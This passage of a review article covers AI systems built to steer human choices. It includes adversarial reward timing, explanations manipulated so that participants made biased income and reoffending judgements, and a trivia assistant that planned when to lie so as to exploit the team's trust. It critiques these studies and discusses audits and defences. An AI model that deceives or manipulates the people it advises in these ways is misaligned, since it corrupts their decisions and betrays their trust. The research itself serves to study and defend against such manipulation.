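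The abstracts also leave out whose choices the networks learned from. The tasks match those in the public data from the 2020 experiments, but nobody in those experiments played both with and without an adversary. If George and colleagues used those data, they must have used a simulation to get each person's susceptibility.

### Auditing behaviour logs

In the proposed audit, the auditor fits a small network to each user's log, finds the point where the network settles after repeated unrewarded picks of one option, and flags users for whom this point has moved outside the range found in unsteered people. George and colleagues call this deployable, but they report no test on new people in their abstracts.

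An audit could fail for lack of data, since fitting a small network to one individual has taken hundreds of trials in other work and many users leave shorter records. An auditor also needs unsteered users for comparison, which a platform that steers everybody doesn't have. Finally, drift can occur without manipulation. For example, couriers' habits will change if restaurants open in the north.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the normal range covers 95% of unsteered people, and a platform steers 100 of its 10,000 users. If the audit caught 60 of them, it would also flag about 495 unsteered users, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. The audit would be more useful for judging a whole platform, where a flag rate well above 5% would be a reason to investigate.

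An auditor with access to the company's records could test the rewards instead of the users. If the timing of payments is unrelated to what players are likely to choose, a player who picks one side 30% of the time should collect about 30% of the payments placed on that side. If players typically collected only 10%, payments would tend to be placed on a side when players were less likely to pick it. This test doesn't require a model of the mind, but the records must include payments that nobody collected.

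### Changing the explanation instead of the reward

A machine that gives advice can influence people through the explanations it gives. Li and Yin tested this with four kinds of judgement in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024). Participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. They saw an AI's recommendation and a score for how much each feature had contributed to it.

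The researchers first recorded 272 people making 15 decisions each and fitted a small network, H, to predict their answers. Some of these people saw explanations with contributions randomly hidden or exaggerated, which gave the network some experience of unusual explanations and should have reduced covariate shift. H predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions, depending on the task. The researchers then searched for a new explanation, e′, that would make

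H(case, recommendation, e′) = target decision,

while the contributions in e′ still added up to support the AI's recommendation. That condition served as the budget.

Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000 because of her education (+0.4) and occupation (+0.3), with her working hours counting slightly against it (−0.1). A manipulated version might give education +0.9, occupation −0.4 and hours −0.4. The total is still positive, but two of the three reasons now point the other way, and a participant may overrule the AI. (These numbers are invented.)

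In the harmful version, the explanations pushed participants toward discriminatory judgments, such as that men had high incomes and women did not, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. All the groups received the same AI predictions. In the income and reoffending tasks, participants' false-positive errors were significantly more unequal than those of people who saw standard explanations. In the bias task, their false-negative errors were significantly more unequal. Three of the eight comparisons (two kinds of error in four tasks) were therefore significant, and a fourth was borderline. This is good evidence of influence, but Li and Yin's statement that people are "easily influenced" goes further than the results.

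In the helpful version, the target decision combined people's own judgement with the AI's in a way that tends to be more accurate than either alone. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. It did not rise significantly for toxic texts, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally noticed nothing wrong, but participants were not asked about tampering and had no original explanations for comparison. Because the search for explanations started from random numbers, the helpful ones did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation any better than the harmful ones did.

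### Trust as something to spend

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an adviser that, unlike Li and Yin's program, reacted to participants' earlier behaviour. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, every student divided influence points among the team members and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to those who were right. The assistant was 75% accurate for the first ten rounds and then worked against the team for the remaining 15.

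A false answer hurts the team only if the students believe it, and each one they catch makes them less likely to believe the next. One of the two models the researchers used for this treats trust as a random quantity with the average

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f),

where n_s and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers and the weights w set how much each counts. With both weights at 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 0.75. Three lies lower it to 0.60. The assistant therefore planned ahead and lied only when the expected damage was worth the lost trust. When it lied, it sided with the most accurate student so far, provided that student was wrong.

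The other model was a neural network fitted to how students had assigned points. The attack based on it lowered scores significantly compared with the first ten rounds (P < 0.01), while the attack based on the trust formula did not (P = 0.12). Every team faced an attack, however, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop. An assistant that made more mistakes at random might also have lowered scores. The researchers could have tested this by giving some teams an assistant that was wrong just as often but at random times.

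Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study attacks on AI have mostly ignored this kind of feedback. They found that only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 dealt meaningfully with human factors. In their account, how much people rely on an AI depends on its past accuracy, their own confidence, the risk and difficulty of the task, and the time available. An attack that fools the AI still fails if the person overrules it, and repeated attacks become less effective as people stop following the AI's advice.

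Fan and colleagues then simulated attacks at different moments in a series of decisions. A few well-timed attacks could do more damage than more frequent ones. No people took part, so the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about trust. The students' growing distrust of the lying assistant is consistent with those assumptions, but the students still lost points before their distrust protected them.

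### Tracking a human attacker

A defender can use the same kind of model. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (Veksler, Buchler and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people played the attacker against a program in 50 rounds of a security game. Each side chose among four strategies. An attacker using the first strategy succeeded 15% of the time against the best defence and 90% against the worst, and each success earned five cents.

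After every round, the program entered the attacker's actual choice and its result into a model that learned using the short Q-learning formula. Veksler and colleagues call this method "model tracing". A second version also re-estimated the learning rate for each attacker.

A defender choosing at random would have picked the best defence 25% of the time. The two tracking programs did only about 7 and 5 percentage points better, apparently because some attackers adapted. The researchers therefore had the second program hide its ability for the first 30 rounds. The table shows how many of the 40 attackers in each group were predictable in the last 20 rounds, meaning the model correctly guessed at least 40% of their choices.

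| Defender in the first 30 rounds | Predictable attackers |
|---|---|
| Tracking the attacker | 10 |
| Choosing randomly from a planned mix | 25 |
| Always using the same strategy | 32 |

About four in 40 attackers would pass that threshold by chance. People became much easier to predict when they faced a simple defender first, so the defender's early play influenced attackers and also concealed the model.

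Veksler and colleagues suggest that some attackers learned to do the opposite of what the model predicted, because five of the 40 attackers it tracked throughout matched its predictions at most 10% of the time. But if all 40 had chosen at random, nearly four would have scored that low on average.

The players were American adults recruited online, and Veksler and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out real-world complications. Later research has recruited people with relevant skills. *General Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)* (2025), from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes an experiment relating known biases to the choices of "cyber-aware" participants. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets (2)* lists further studies from the same programme, including one on loss aversion in which 34 people did a hacking task under the threat of losing resources.

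### How far do the results carry?

Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in a statement by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2021). The best argument that the method could apply widely is that the same procedure (recording people, fitting a model, and searching for inputs that change the model's behaviour) has worked with rewards, shapes, repayments, explanations and advice. Some researchers expect much stronger effects from richer media. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) named targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest fears about AI, and imagined video, sound and text generated live for a particular person's brain. The games provide no direct evidence for this forecast.

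As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the 2020 experiments. The sceptical case comes mainly from wider criticism of decision research. *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (2023) warns that researchers tend to be optimistic about how laboratory behaviour relates to life outside the lab, and that results are hard to interpret when participants have no clear goal tied to their pay. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue for studying well-defined decision problems, where researchers can say how much performance people lose and why.

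The two-option game meets part of this standard, because players earn money for what they are trying to do. But nobody tells them how the program places payments, so there is no agreed answer to what an ideal player should believe. The machine does cause their preference for the target, but calling that preference a mistake requires an extra assumption. Li and Yin's tasks have right answers but a weak incentive. Participants earned a $1 bonus only if they got more than 85% right, and in the reoffending task even the AI was right only 62% of the time.

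Sceptics can also object that players can't leave the games without giving up their pay, while an app's users can delete it. A designer could address this by recording how people play when they have a button for leaving, and treating leaving as one more action in the learner model. The machine would then have to steer people without driving them away, which would probably weaken its influence. The students in Musaffar and colleagues' experiment had something like an easy exit, since they could give the assistant no points, but the attack still lowered their scores.

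Reputation should restrain a machine like MAX, which exploits investors it will never meet again. *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* supports this. Repeated betrayal led people to see an opponent as more competitive than it was, and comparable amounts of unexpected help did not bias them as strongly towards trust. A company that openly cheated its customers might therefore take a long time to win them back. Reputation gives much less protection against hidden payments, because people don't know they have been betrayed.

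Advice from other people may help more in that case. A courier who works in the north could ask one who works in the south how often bonuses appear there, and learn what the app is hiding. The students in the trivia game also talked to each other and still lost points, but they had all seen the same answers from the assistant. Advice should work best when people have seen different parts of what the machine does.

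The case that the method generalises is therefore stronger than the case that its effects do. Even in simulation, an adversary trained on one kind of learner did poorly against another, so a program tuned to 100 quick choices is unlikely to work unchanged on a courier. A field experiment could measure which effects persist outside the lab. An app could randomly assign consenting users to receive either timed or randomly placed bonuses, with the same total for each zone, and follow them for several months. Including users who quit in the analysis would show whether leaving limits the machine's influence or only removes the people it annoys.

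### Protective and helpful uses

If a model predicts when people will trust a machine too much, designers can also use it to decide when to warn them. Musaffar and colleagues suggest using their model to find the biases that distort trust and to build assistants that counter them. Fan and colleagues' account implies that a warning should be most useful after a run of good advice, when people have stopped checking. A designer could train the machine to time its warnings by limiting it to, say, three and rewarding it when people catch errors. People would learn to ignore warnings that came too often, much as they learn to ignore an adviser that lies too often. Nobody appears to have tested a program like this on people.

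Security researchers took model tracing from computer tutors, which helped students with high-school mathematics by following each student's steps. Veksler and colleagues also explored a way to pass on expertise by having 61 people sort network alerts into threats and false alarms, then training a model on the four best performers. The other participants caught 72.5% of threats in the test batch. If they had also accepted every threat the model highlighted, they would have caught 90.4%, but their false alarms would have risen from 29.8% to 34.3%. The higher figures are projections, since no participant saw the highlights, and real analysts might not trust the model's highlights.

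Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that an open-loop adversary could help design experiments. A psychologist may want to produce a certain pattern of behaviour, such as a strong habit, without knowing which delays or reward probabilities will bring it about. The adversary could search for those settings in simulation, and the psychologist would then try them on people. The adversary's tactics are also worth studying. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that these tactics exploit something like the familiar cognitive biases, which the learner model has learned from human play without anyone naming them. If a tactic works on people but matches no known bias, psychologists would have a new effect to explain.
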